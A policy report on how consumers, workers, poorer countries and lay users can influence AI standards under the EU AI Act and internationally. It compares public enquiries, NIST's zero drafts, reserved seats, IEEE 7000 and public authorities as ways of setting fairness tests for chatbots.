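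European consumer and worker organisations cannot easily influence international standards while they are being written. Their right to take part in CEN and CENELEC does not extend to ISO and IEC, and Dornier estimated that following both the European and the international work would require twice the resources. The Commission is less worried, because many European experts take part in the international work and the Commission can refuse to cite an unsuitable text in the Official Journal.

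Poorer countries face a similar problem. A national standards body can join SC 42 as a participating member with a vote or as an observer without one. A small African country that participates formally has the same vote as the United States. But voting comes late in the process, and a country that wants to shape the text needs experts who can attend working groups for several years. The expenses that strain a European non-profit are even harder for a standards body with a small budget to cover, and a country with few AI companies has fewer employers willing to help. The 2004 figures divide participants by type of employer and do not show how many came from poorer countries. People in these countries use the same chatbots as everyone else, often in languages that the companies have tested less, and they rely on their national body being able to afford to send someone who will raise problems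 in those languages.

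## What has been tried to bring the public into standard-setting?

The EU funds four organisations that take part in European standard-setting: ANEC for consumers, ETUC for workers, the Environmental Coalition on Standards (ECOS) for environmental interests and Small Business Standards (SBS) for small companies. They are called Annex III organisations, after the annex of the EU's 2012 standardisation law that sets out the criteria for them. Standards bodies have also opened drafts to public comment, reserved seats for different interests, and told engineers to ask people about their values for each new product.

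### A seat, an opinion and no vote

An Annex III organisation can send an observer to any technical committee of CEN and CENELEC and an expert to any working group, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Annex III Organizations* (2026). Its experts can read working documents and comment on drafts like any other expert. Only Annex III organisations can submit a favourable or unfavourable opinion on a draft while the national bodies are voting on it. All the voters see the opinion, but it does not count towards the result.

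ETUC rarely uses this right, while ANEC uses it more. ANEC's *List of comments 2026* (2026), whose latest entry dates from mid-February, records unfavourable opinions on draft standards for tumble dryers, ovens and water-bed heaters, and favourable ones on football goals and cigarette lighters. It also lists comments on five AI drafts, but no formal opinion on any.

The European Commission told the Ombudsman that it gives an average of €1.65 million a year to SBS, €1.37 million to ANEC, €833,000 to ECOS and €366,000 to ETUC. The total, about €4.2 million a year, is for work on all standards, from playgrounds to wind turbines. SBS, which speaks for businesses, gets the largest share, almost 40 per cent. A small company that sells software for screening job applicants may want a standard that is cheap to follow, even if the applicants may want a stricter one.

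ETUC has the equivalent of 3.6 full-time staff overseeing its standards work, and between 14 and 17 experts on technical committees. It joins a project only if the standard directly affects workers and ETUC has a suitable expert and the resources to stay involved for several years. ETUC also points out that it doesn't have an expert for each of the 34 national bodies that vote.

To reach some of those voters, ANEC used a grant from a charitable fund to set up a task force of nine consumer experts from eight countries in 2025, as its *Ongoing and past projects* describes. The experts learned how AI standardisation works so that they could join the national mirror committees. The task force is a sensible use of a small grant, but 26 countries have no member on it.

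SBS, the small-business body, leads one of JTC 21's working groups. ETUC is active in several of the groups, and ECOS seems mainly to monitor the work.

ISO gives these organisations no such rights, but its consumer policy committee, COPOLCO, has written recommendations on AI for ISO's technical committees. COPOLCO based them on a review of what consumer and other civil society organisations had asked for, then consulted its members in autumn 2024 and held a ballot the following spring. It presents the recommendations as guidance and tools, which a drafting committee can presumably use or ignore.

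### The inclusiveness task group

SBS and ETUC also proposed the inclusiveness task group that JTC 21 set up in January 2023. The group meets monthly, and its active participants include civil society organisations, a few industry representatives and Commission officials. Philippe Saint-Aubin of ETUC and Cezara Popovici of ANEC co-chair it, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The group publishes the newsletter, studies who takes part and proposes ways to broaden participation, but it does not draft standards.

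In April 2025 the task group and the AI Standards Hub, a British initiative, held an online workshop on the draft risk management standard. ETUC reported that the editors explained the draft's structure to selected civil society organisations from several countries, which could then share their views. The public enquiry on the draft closed more than a year later, so there was still time to change its structure. Because the workshop was by invitation only, it brought in more representatives but no ordinary users.

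ETUC reports that 146 of 195 eligible people answered the group's survey of JTC 21, a better response than the Commission's account suggested, and that a summary is now on the committee's website. The Commission says more than half of the respondents came from outside industry. If so, at least 38 per cent of all 195 did, even if everyone who didn't answer worked for industry.

The task group presented its proposals at a plenary meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025. A month earlier, CEN and CENELEC's technical board had adopted measures that worked against these proposals. To speed up the six most delayed drafts, it asked JTC 21 to have small groups of "already active experts" finish them before the working groups saw them for final comments, according to ETUC. A consumer expert who had joined that year would probably not have qualified. After some experts objected, the committee's chair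 wrote an implementation plan that took their concerns into account.

At the Copenhagen meeting, Commission officials blamed the delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise. If they were right, small groups of experienced people were a reasonable way to finish the work. The task group's aims were still hard to reconcile with the deadline, because newcomers need time to learn and experienced members need time to answer their questions.

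### Did the representatives change any text?

ANEC and ETUC have both taken part in the drafting. ANEC worked on the quality management standard, EN 18286. ETUC's AI task force met on 13 June 2025 to agree joint comments on two drafts and sent them to the working group, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Shaping European Standards Supporting the AI Act*. ETUC also contributed to the risk management draft, as CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act* reports. CEN-CENELEC's accounts don't identify any clause that either organisation succeeded or failed in changing. The minutes might include this, but JTC 21 doesn't publish them.

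The risk management draft, prEN 18228, explicitly considers the needs of vulnerable people, a subject ANEC has campaigned on. In December 2025, ANEC held a webinar on consumer vulnerability with Malcolm Fisk, one of its experts in JTC 21. The draft is weak evidence of ANEC's influence, though, because Article 9 of the AI Act already requires providers to consider whether a high-risk system could harm children or other vulnerable groups. The drafters would have had to address the subject even without ANEC. ANEC may have strengthened the wording, but only someone who could compare successive drafts would know.

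ETUC reports that the working group on risk management set aside contributions to a catalogue of risks so that it could finish the main standard sooner, and that it planned to return to them in 2026. It is unclear who wrote the contributions.

Getting a comment accepted takes persistence. An editor answers the comments on a draft, and anyone who dislikes an answer can file a "reconsideration request", which the working group discusses. The risk management draft attracted more than 400 requests. For a draft on transparency and human oversight, the editor's answers came out in December 2025 and the deadline for requests was 4 January, so volunteers would have had to work during part of their Christmas holidays. ANEC's experts seem to have met the deadline, since its list includes comments and reconsideration requests on that draft.

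A demand is also easier to win if someone can test it. In the European AI & Society Fund's *Interview with Chiara Giovannini & Liz Coll, ANEC*, the two ANEC representatives say that a standard's provisions must be clear, unambiguous and replicable. One of their examples is that internet-connected consumer products should not have universal default passwords, a requirement anyone can check on a baby monitor. A demand that a chatbot treat learners of English fairly needs much more work before a committee could adopt it, and a consumer organisation may not have the engineers to do it. ANEC's checklist on fundamental rights may help a little by giving civil society groups something definite to compare a draft standard with.

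Sometimes a representative would rather have no standard. CEN-CENELEC's *Proposal for an ISO standard on AI in Human Resource Management* explains that ETUC opposed a proposed ISO standard on the use of technology in human resources, partly because JTC 21 was already working on standards for the AI Act. ETUC also thinks that unions and employers should settle some workplace questions by negotiation. ANEC and BEUC's *For a standardisation governance act* (2024) raises a similar concern, finding that the boundary between legislation and standards is blurred on consumer protection and fundamental rights. A seat on a drafting committee is of limited use to a representative who opposes having a standard, since the committee exists to write one.

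### The 1,288 comments on EN 18286

People can comment in a public enquiry without belonging to their national standards body. By 2025, 31 of the 34 national bodies had an online platform for comments, according to CEN.

The enquiry on EN 18286, the first for an AI Act standard, drew 1,288 comments. The draft failed the accompanying vote because too few national bodies supported it and those bodies represented too small a share of the population.

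This failure probably helped the commenters more than success would have. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) had announced that if a draft passed the enquiry vote and skipped the formal vote, the committee would deal with any comments in the next version. Had EN 18286 passed the enquiry vote, CEN and CENELEC could have published it early in 2026 without acting on any of the 1,288 comments, and companies would have started to follow it.

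Instead, the project editor prepared responses to the comments, and the working group scheduled a five-day meeting in London in early March to consider objections to those responses. The national bodies, which had rejected the draft in January, approved the standard in June, so the text presumably changed in ways that mattered to at least some of them. This is the strongest evidence that an open enquiry affected a European AI standard, but the comments were backed by the national votes against the draft. If the draft had narrowly passed, the same 1,288 comments could have been left for the second edition.

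CEN and CENELEC's members know who commented, but the published total doesn't show which comments came from trade unions, software companies or private citizens. It is also a poor guide to how many people took part, since 38 comments from each of the 34 national bodies would be enough to produce a total of 1,292. Most comments probably came from people who already followed the work.

Deadlines can also keep outsiders from being heard. ETUC's newsletter warned that some national consultations might close before the European one. In Germany, by contrast, DIN (2026) published its version of the draft on 20 February and accepted comments until 20 April, although the European enquiry had closed in January and the London meeting was in March. Unless DIN had also consulted people earlier, a German who used the full period would have missed the main discussion. DIN charged at least €149.80 for a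 copy, though people can also register with it to read and comment on drafts.

### NIST's zero drafts

In the United States, NIST launched its "zero drafts" pilot in March 2025 to gather comments before a standards body starts work. *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, a presentation by Dunietz, the head of NIST's AI standards group, starts from two demands that NIST kept hearing. People wanted standards quickly, and they wanted a much wider range of people to help write them.

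NIST proposed four topics and asked which it should pursue. It chose documentation of AI models and datasets, and methods for testing AI systems. For each chosen topic, it publishes an outline, takes comments, writes a draft, takes more comments and revises the draft. It then submits the revised draft to a standards body as a proposal. By the end of July 2026, the documentation draft was out for comment, while the testing topic still had only an outline.

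This is very open compared with JTC 21. Anyone can read the drafts for free and email comments, which become part of the public record. The comments also arrive while the text is still easy to change, whereas in a formal enquiry a commenter has to persuade people who may have spent two years agreeing on a paragraph.

The documentation project seems to have changed since it began. NIST still lists it under a title about describing *systems* for transparency "among AI actors", meaning the organisations that build and use AI, but the project now covers models and datasets rather than whole systems, and its documents are for the public. Writing for the public is an improvement for lay users. Leaving out whole systems is a loss, for the reason the Center for Democracy & Technology gave when it asked NIST for more guidance on them. NIST says it used people's input to choose and scope the topics,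 but it does not connect either change to a particular comment.

The Center for Democracy & Technology has policy staff, and NIST's other channels also favour organisations. Besides email, Dunietz lists a working group on AI standards, NIST's AI consortium, and listening sessions hosted by outside organisations. A listening session could reach lay users if a library or a patients' group hosted one, but NIST waits for hosts to come forward.

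The pilot also gives commenters no say during formal standardisation, when the usual committees take over and NIST expects its drafts to change. A committee could remove a field that a commenter had persuaded NIST to add, such as one on how a company handles users' conversations, and the commenter would need a seat on the committee to object.

### Reserved seats in ISO 26000

ISO once tried to balance a committee's membership. In 2005, when it began work on ISO 26000, its guidance on social responsibility, it divided the experts into six categories: industry, government, labour, consumers, non-governmental organisations, and a mixed category for services, support, research and others. National bodies could nominate an expert from each category. ISO published the guidance in 2010.

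An arrangement like this would answer one complaint about JTC 21, since outsiders would at least know which interest each expert was supposed to represent. It would not settle how to classify consultants, who could join the mixed category in ISO 26000 even if most of their income came from industry.

Equal numbers of seats do not guarantee equal influence either. Delegates still had to find the time and money to take part, and most needed good English. The labour delegates had some outside help, because ISO had signed an agreement with the International Labour Organization to keep the text consistent with international labour standards. Consumer delegates had no comparable set of international rules to rely on. Delegates from all six categories shaped the drafting, but the national bodies voted on the final text.

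ISO 26000 was also an easier subject for this experiment than the AI Act would be. It gives guidance rather than requirements, and ISO does not intend it for certification. A company that disliked a paragraph could accept it to reach agreement and later ignore it. Companies would probably fight much harder over a harmonised standard for AI, because ignoring one means losing the presumption of conformity.

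### Asking about values, one product at a time

IEEE 7000, published in 2021, takes the question to the companies that build products. It doesn't say which values a system must respect. It sets out a process by which engineers find out what matters to the people concerned and turn this into requirements. For a chatbot that helps people write job applications, the process would work roughly like this:

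1. The team describes how people will use the chatbot and whom it could affect. This includes applicants who use it, but also employers and applicants who don't use it.
2. It asks these people, or others who can speak for them, about the chatbot's possible benefits and harms, its effects on people's character, and the duties it might help or hinder. These questions come from three traditions in ethics, and the team can add others that matter locally. It then names the values behind the answers and ranks them.
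3. It turns each important value into requirements. If learners of English say they want a fair chance, one requirement might be that the chatbot's letters for them are as good as those it writes for fluent speakers.
4. It designs the product to meet these requirements, giving most attention to the values at greatest risk, and checks whether the design works.
5. Throughout, it keeps records and tells stakeholders what they need to know about the system.

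This process could narrow the interpretation gap, because people can explain what they mean by "fair" when the engineers decide how to test for it. It also lets the team trace each product requirement back to what someone said. Benk and colleagues' 68 criteria could be a starting point for the second step, though the team would still have to ask people about its own product.

Under IEEE 7000, the company decides whom to ask, and its managers can rank the values to suit the business. A team could follow every step and still conclude that its customers care more about speed than about learners of English. The standard changes what goes into a product's requirements, but the answers users give do not automatically reach the committees that write other standards.

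### What companies do when guidance recommends participation

Companies already consult some of their users, mainly to make products that sell. Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, compared this practice with published guidance on responsible AI. They analysed 56 documents from 29 organisations, including the OECD, UN bodies and Amnesty International. Twenty-six of these organisations wanted companies to involve stakeholders so that affected people would have more power over decisions. The researchers then surveyed 130 AI practitioners, most of whom answered about one specific system they had worked on, and interviewed ten of them.

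Fifty-eight per cent of the practitioners involved people in order to understand stakeholders' needs and 48 per cent to make the product easier to use, but only 11 per cent did so to give agency to people affected by it.

Their choice of whom to involve followed from this. Fifty-eight per cent involved typical end users. Only 4 per cent involved the general public, although 28 per cent said their system affected it, so at most about one in seven practitioners with such a system involved the public. Eleven per cent involved affected people who did not use the system, although 32 per cent said their system affected such people.

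Kallina and colleagues found no significant evidence that practitioners were more likely to involve a group when they expected the system to affect it. The test had little chance of detecting such a link for the public, because 4 per cent of the 130 practitioners is only about five people. The low numbers are better evidence than this test that companies rarely ask the public.

Practitioners also tended to consult users late. About four in ten used prototype or usability tests, which usually take place after a company has decided what to build. None of the ten interviewees had worked out a system's purpose with its users. A learner of English might therefore be asked whether a chatbot's buttons are easy to find, but not whether the company should collect data on her first language.

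Eight of the ten interviewees said what they learned from stakeholders could conflict with their company's commercial interests. One reported serious risks to a vulnerable group and found that management worried only about bad press. The same person described pressure to "try and get the answers that we want".

Three-quarters of the survey sample came from Prolific, which had no filter for AI practitioners, so the researchers used related filters and screening questions. The interviewees had volunteered, and many seemed to care more about participation than their employers did, so practice elsewhere may be worse. The study did not look separately at companies that follow IEEE 7000. They may well do better, but their habits would have to differ greatly from those Kallina and colleagues found.

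### Which routes reach lay users?

Of these routes, only the public enquiry and NIST's zero drafts let a lay user comment directly on a standard. The user has to find and understand the draft, and the people who comment are not a representative sample. Professionals speak for users in the Annex III organisations and as delegates in ISO 26000. Companies that follow IEEE 7000 may question lay users in person, but only about a product. In ordinary product testing, companies reach many users but ask them little about values.

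None of these routes requires a standards committee to ask a cross-section of users about a draft. The confidentiality rules would make this difficult while a working group is still writing, but not once the draft is open to public enquiry. ANEC or a national body could then show several hundred people pairs of chatbot answers that the draft's bias test would pass or fail, ask which ones seemed unfair, and submit the results as a comment. A short online questionnaire like Benk and colleagues' would probably be affordable even on ANEC's budget.

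## Should users' preferences decide what a standard says?

Suppose ANEC showed several hundred people pairs of chatbot answers, and most of them thought that some answers the draft's bias test would pass were unfair. The committee would learn that its test doesn't match what people mean by fairness, but it would still have to decide whether to change the test. Some people would leave that decision to engineers. Others would let users say what matters most and have engineers work out how to measure it. Representatives of consumers, workers and small businesses could negotiate the test with industry inside the committee. Or legislatures and public authorities could decide instead of the committee, on the grounds that questions about values belong to them.

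### Leaving the decision to experts

Letting experts decide works well for many physical products. Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, oppose it for AI but give good examples of it working elsewhere. In the early nineteenth century, steam boilers sometimes exploded on riverboats, and in 1836 the private Franklin Institute developed safety standards for them. Everyone agreed that boilers should not explode, so engineers only had to work out how to prevent it. Under Canada's toy safety rules, a doll fails if its outer fabric, held at 45 degrees, ignites within one second of touching a flame and the flame then travels 127 millimetres in seven seconds or less. Parents want toys that don't burn easily, but experts can choose details such as the test angle without consulting them.

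The European Commission made a similar case for AI when it told the Ombudsman that turning legal requirements into specifications requires people with a high level of technical expertise. Davis and Schmidt (2025) add in *Standardised bias?* that lawmakers can keep a law general and independent of any particular technology if standards bodies fill in the details.

Experts may hope to avoid ethical questions by keeping to measurement. In *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts on AI standards about fairness in language models. They point to an ISO and IEC report that treats bias as a special case of inaccuracy and does not deal directly with fairness.

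But a standard also needs a line between acceptable and unacceptable results. Under the US four-fifths rule, a hiring procedure may be discriminatory if one group's selection rate is less than 80 per cent of the most favoured group's. If a tool shortlists 50 per cent of men and 38 per cent of women, the ratio is 76 per cent, which suggests possible discrimination. If it shortlists 41 per cent of women, the ratio is 82 per cent and the tool passes. An engineer can calculate the ratio, but no engineering result shows that the line should be 80 per cent rather than 90. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that UK equality laws would make it illegal to deploy a standard based on this rule there.

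### Priorities from users, methods from experts

Benk and colleagues' survey gives a rough picture of users' priorities, and *Chain of Alignment* also draws on the public's wishes, which it would combine with experts' methods. A user can say without knowing any statistics that she would accept a slower chatbot if it treated learners of English better, and an engineer has no special authority to tell her she is wrong.

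However, the method used to measure a priority can undo the choice of that priority. Suppose a chatbot answers 90 out of 100 test questions correctly for fluent speakers and 80 for learners. Learners get 89 per cent as many correct answers, so the chatbot would pass a test modelled on the four-fifths rule. But they also get twice as many wrong answers, 20 instead of 10, so it would fail a test that allowed learners at most one and a half times as many errors. Both tests measure "equal output" using the same data. Hadfield and Clark point out that there are many statistical measures of fairness and that no system can satisfy them all.

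Users could help choose between the two tests if experts showed them what each would let through. Experts and users would then have to consult each other several times, which is slower and more expensive than a single survey. Involving users in this choice would also blur the division of labour, because they would then be judging methods.

### Bargaining inside the committee

An expert who represents consumers on the committee can make deals, which isn't possible through a survey. If companies say it is too expensive to test a chatbot in 20 languages, she can accept ten if they publish the results. She can also object when a later draft weakens the agreement.

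Some representatives want more bargaining power. SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), issued in December with two other business organisations, calls for stronger representation of small and medium-sized companies under the proposed EU law on standardisation. According to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026), the Commission's proposal would already strengthen standards bodies' duty to ensure that small companies, civil society, academics and public authorities can take part. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, still have to examine the proposal.

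But negotiators need time as well as seats. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable in standards work. Another said that Big Tech pays experts to spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society experts struggle to find five. Gornet (2025) interviewed members of JTC 21 for *From trustworthy AI to technical standards* and heard similar frustration from academics and civil society experts, while large companies tended to send teams.

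Bringing in more people can also make agreement harder. Some of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that participants who could attend only occasionally were replaced by others who reopened questions the group had nearly settled. A newcomer may be right to reopen a question, particularly if nobody like her was there when the group discussed it, but a committee that works by consensus can't keep reopening questions indefinitely.

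Davis and Schmidt describe a dilemma that adding seats to a standards body would not remove. The body arguably lacks the legitimacy to settle a contested question about bias on its own, but if it seeks agreement among people with opposed interests, it may never find any.

ANEC represents consumers in negotiations over standards but wants some questions kept out of them. It states in a factsheet that standards "must not decide fundamental rights" and that legislators must define the essential requirements. In its comments on the law's revision, ANEC also asks the Commission to keep final responsibility for checking that harmonised standards comply with the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

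### Giving value questions to public authorities

Hadfield and Clark argue that AI standards are not purely technical, because they involve trade-offs that people can't reasonably be expected to agree on. They say that governments create a "democratic deficit" when they leave these choices to private standards bodies. In their example, regulators, judges and juries decide whether an employer has discriminated, using legislation and earlier cases as well as statistics, and are ultimately accountable to the public, unlike engineers who choose a statistical measure of bias. Hadfield and Clark don't think more open committees would solve this, because they object to private bodies making such choices at all.

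The AI Act uses the methods of product safety law to protect fundamental rights as well as safety. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* argues that a technical standard cannot certify compliance with those rights, because that requires a judge.

Hadfield and Clark propose "regulatory markets" to supply the technical detail. A government would set an outcome, such as that hiring practices have no unjustifiable disparate impact on protected groups. Private regulators would develop ways to achieve it, and the government would license the regulators that could demonstrate results. Employers would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator, which might regularly sample their hiring tool's decisions. Competition should encourage regulators to find better and cheaper methods. It could also encourage companies to choose the most lenient regulator, so the scheme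 depends on the government's audits and its willingness to withdraw licences. Clark works at Anthropic, which AI regulation would affect.

University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* describes a 2025 report by Karen Yeung and the consultant Patricia Shaw, which recommends using existing EU powers to divide standard-setting into two tracks. CEN, CENELEC and ETSI would keep standards that mainly help products work together or provide minimum protection for health and safety. The Commission would preside over "common specifications" where a product affects many kinds of people in different contexts, including cases where their interests directly conflict with the provider's or where protecting them is politically controversial. Yeung and Shaw want the Commission's process to be more open and participatory than JTC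 21's, but they leave the exact criteria and procedures for further work.

A bias test for a hiring chatbot would clearly belong with the Commission under this proposal. An employer may want a cheap tool while an applicant wants a careful one, and people disagree politically about how to treat different groups fairly. A common file format for test results could stay with the standards bodies.

Article 41 of the EU AI Act already allows the Commission to issue common specifications, but only if no reference to a harmonised standard covering the requirements has been published and none is expected within a reasonable period. The power extends to general-purpose AI models, so the Commission could in principle use it for language models. It would have to consult the Act's advisory forum of stakeholders, and a committee of national government representatives would vote on the text. The Act does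 not require a survey of users.

When JTC 21 was about to miss its August 2025 deadline, Yeung and Shaw saw an opportunity for the Commission to step in. The EU later postponed the high-risk rules instead. According to The Brussels Times, the Commission's proposal of October 2026 would clarify the use of common specifications but still treat them as a back-up for when standards are not ready. Yeung and Shaw would use common specifications even if a standards body could deliver on time, because of the kind of question involved.

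In its policy brief *Common Specifications*, Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium) asks the EU to use common specifications only in exceptional cases, with clearer safeguards for inclusiveness and legitimacy. These safeguards would matter because Commission officials are not elected and would probably need advice from many of the same engineers. Moving a decision to a public authority gives citizens someone to hold responsible, but the authority would still have to find out what users expect.

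A government can set exact thresholds without democratic legitimacy. Hadfield and Clark describe a Chinese standard for generative AI that requires a model to refuse at least 95 per cent of the test questions it should refuse and at most 5 per cent of those it should answer. The underlying regulation requires services to follow "core socialist values". Users who disagree with the values behind the thresholds have even less say.

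### What standards bodies can competently settle

Roberts and Ziosi deliberately interviewed a range of people, including those who write standards, those who work for competing organisations, and those in governments and companies that adopt standards. Insiders know the process best but have an interest in defending it. One interviewee said that some standards-makers see every problem as one for ISO to solve.

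Interviewees generally thought international standards could help make language models fairer. They respected the standards bodies' reputation and procedures, but many doubted that these bodies could resolve disputes about values. One said the process works well for deciding on proper procedure but has little tradition of settling ethical questions. Others thought standards could give fairly abstract technical guidance without prescribing an ethical position.

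Language models also create a technical problem. Most existing work on bias concerns systems that sort people or things into categories, such as applicants to interview or reject, and a tester can compare the results for different groups. A language model writes text, so a tester must also consider how it describes people, whether it repeats stereotypes, and how biases in one model affect the many products built on it. ISO standards take 18 to 36 months to develop, by which time companies may have replaced the models the committee had in mind.

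Roberts and Ziosi conclude that standards bodies should concentrate on well-established problems and general procedures. Business consortia such as MLCommons, and governments' AI safety institutes, could write the detailed specifications for testing new models. For example, a standard might require a company to test for bias before each release, while a consortium supplied the test questions. This would be faster, but the consortium would then decide whether to count correct answers or errors. Roberts and Ziosi's proposals for wider participation mainly concern the standards bodies, so users could have even less influence over that decision.

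Gornet also found that standards bodies keep to general requirements, but she sees this as avoidance. In her thesis, last updated in March 2025, she argues that many value choices in European AI regulation are made only at the last stage, in technical standards. The committees respond by "playing it safe" and writing standards that largely repeat the principles in ethics charters. JTC 21's technical specialists were confused by the AI Act's emphasis on ethics and fundamental rights, and were under pressure to deliver good work on time.

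Her remedy is to write standards for particular uses. A standard for hiring tools could refer to employment law and define who the applicants are, whereas one for all AI systems has to cover medical devices too. Such standards would be more useful to companies, but a committee would have to make more of the choices that Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees doubted it could make. Narrowing the subject removes some disagreements, but recruiters and applicants would still disagree about how much inequality is acceptable.

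In 2023, the Ada Lovelace Institute proposed creating a benchmarking institute to take up the questions that JTC 21 avoids or answers inadequately. The new institute would write more substantive standards to complement the committee's rules on procedures and documents. Like a consortium, it would need some way to learn what the public wants.

These studies are good evidence that standards bodies struggle with questions about values. They are weaker evidence that anyone else would do better, because neither group of interviewees had tried the alternatives on the same problem.

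### When an average ranking fails five users

Users' priorities may also sometimes be a poor guide. For example, a committee might ask 100 chatbot users to rank four features: accuracy, data protection, speed and accessibility. Accessibility means that the chatbot works with a screen reader, software that reads text aloud to blind people. Five of the users are blind and rank accessibility first. The other 95 do not need it and rank it last.

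| Feature | Rank given by 95 users | Rank given by 5 users | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 | 2 | 1.05 |
| Data protection | 2 | 3 | 2.05 |
| Speed | 3 | 4 | 3.05 |
| Accessibility | 4 | 1 | 3.85 |

Accessibility comes last, with an average rank of (95 × 4 + 5 × 1) ÷ 100 = 3.85. If both groups kept the same rankings, it would stay last until 25 of the 100 users were blind, when it would tie with speed. Using ratings instead of rankings would not necessarily help. If the 95 users gave accessibility 60 points out of 100 and the five gave it 100, its average would be 62, and speed would still score higher if everyone gave it 70.

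The ranking in this example doesn't show how much worse it is for one person to be excluded completely than for another to get a slightly slower answer. If a committee dropped accessibility because it came last, five people would be unable to use the product so that 95 could have a faster one, even though nobody had made a mistake or wished anyone harm.

Those five users have a claim to accessibility regardless of their number. The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which the EU has joined, requires its parties to take appropriate measures to give disabled people equal access to information and communication technology. The AI Act also requires high-risk systems to comply with EU accessibility rules. An ordinary chatbot may fall outside that provision, but its users have the same moral claim to accessibility.

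People who want users to set priorities can accept all this and treat rights as a minimum that no survey may lower, asking users only about choices above it. They can also ask users a different question. The 95 users said what mattered most to them personally, and might well have agreed that a chatbot should work for blind people. The emphasis on accessibility in the public constitution of 2023 also suggests such support. So an average ranking can understate support for a minority, although the minority's rights should not depend on that support.

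Rights also leave many details open, and users' preferences can help settle them. A sighted engineer may not notice that a screen reader starts again from the beginning whenever the chatbot adds a sentence, but the five blind users would notice immediately. Their views on how to make the chatbot accessible should count for far more than those of the other 95, because blind users know the barriers and bear the consequences.

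### People who are affected but don't use the model

The users of a hiring chatbot are recruiters, but much of the risk falls on applicants. A survey of users could record exactly what recruiters want and still lead to a standard that is bad for applicants. A chatbot may also spread a false accusation about someone who never uses it.

A committee could survey affected people as well as users, but it would have to decide how many of each to ask. Suppose 80 per cent of recruiters and 20 per cent of applicants would rather have a faster decision than an explanation of it. In a sample with three recruiters for every applicant, 65 per cent would prefer speed. With three applicants for every recruiter, only 35 per cent would. The committee can publish the two groups' results separately, which is more honest than averaging them, but someone still has to decide whose preference the standard should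 follow.

Yeung and Shaw want a public authority to handle conflicts like this one. A legislature can give applicants a right to an explanation even if recruiters are the ones who buy and use the product. It may still need to ask applicants what kind of explanation would help them, since a page of statistics might be of little use to someone who wants to know whether to apply again.

### Do views that change with information count?

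The teacher in Benk and colleagues' study put accountability first only after discussing it. If a conversation of less than an hour can change someone's priorities, a committee may wonder whether to write any of them into a standard that will last for years.

But people should change their minds when they learn something relevant. Standards bodies hold meetings partly because experts may revise their views after hearing each other's objections, and it would be unfair to treat the same behaviour in users as proof that they have no real opinions. Some views are also quite stable. Americans' concern about AI hardly changed between 2024 and 2026, although the technology changed a great deal.

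A committee can ask people again after they have read or discussed the arguments, as deliberative methods do. But whoever writes the briefing can influence their answers. A company could explain in detail how much a fairness test costs and mention only briefly what happens to people when no test is done. To check for this, the committee could give one group a briefing written by industry and another group a briefing written by a consumer organisation. If both groups reached similar conclusions, the committee could trust them more. If they didn't, it would at least know which information had made the difference.

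### Consultation for show

Organisations can also consult people just to appear to listen. Gornet analysed 436 ethics charters and found that organisations used them for communication and influence. A consultation can serve the same purpose. A company might invite thousands of comments, adopt only those it already agreed with, and then describe its rules as the public's.

NIST and the AI Standards Hub have invited a wider range of people to comment on drafts, but some of Roberts and Ziosi's civil society interviewees doubted that they could have meaningful influence without participating fully. Learning the process takes so long that almost no lay user could do that. Even organisations that do participate fully may have little effect.

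Organisers can make a consultation harder to ignore. Before showing people the pairs of chatbot answers, a committee could announce that it will revise its fairness test if the test passes an answer that more than 60 per cent of English learners call unfair. Afterwards, it could publish the results and explain any decision to depart from them. The committee should not claim to be consulting anyone if no result could change the standard.

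Such a promise matters only if it is enforced. The comments on EN 18286 had influence because the national bodies had voted against the draft. A user survey might have similar influence if some of those bodies agreed not to approve a draft until the working group had answered the survey's findings. The current rules don't require this, and the European Ombudsman can only encourage the Commission to seek more openness.

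### Who would decide each part

A fairness test for learners of English requires separate decisions about which systems and people it covers (scope), what takes precedence when fairness conflicts with privacy or cost (priorities), how much worse the answers to learners are allowed to be (threshold), and how testers choose the questions and grade the answers (test methods).

| Part of the standard | Experts decide | Users set priorities | Stakeholders bargain | Public authorities settle values |
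|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Committee experts, within the law and the Commission's request | Users and affected people name the problems; experts define the systems | Industry, consumer and worker representatives negotiate it | The legislature, or the Commission in a common specification |
| Priorities | Committee experts | Users, within limits set by rights | Representatives negotiate them | The legislature |
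| Threshold | Committee experts | Experts propose one after showing users the consequences | Representatives negotiate it | The legislature or a public authority |
| Test methods | Committee experts | Experts | Experts draft them and representatives can object | Standards bodies, or licensed private regulators under Hadfield and Clark's proposal |

Under every arrangement, experts do most of the work on test methods. Deciding who should set the threshold is much harder, because what the threshold requires depends on the method. A legislature could require that learners receive at most 1.5 times as many wrong answers as fluent speakers. But if experts then counted only dangerous errors as wrong, a chatbot that constantly misunderstood learners' ordinary questions could still pass. Whoever sets the threshold would also need a say in what counts as an error.
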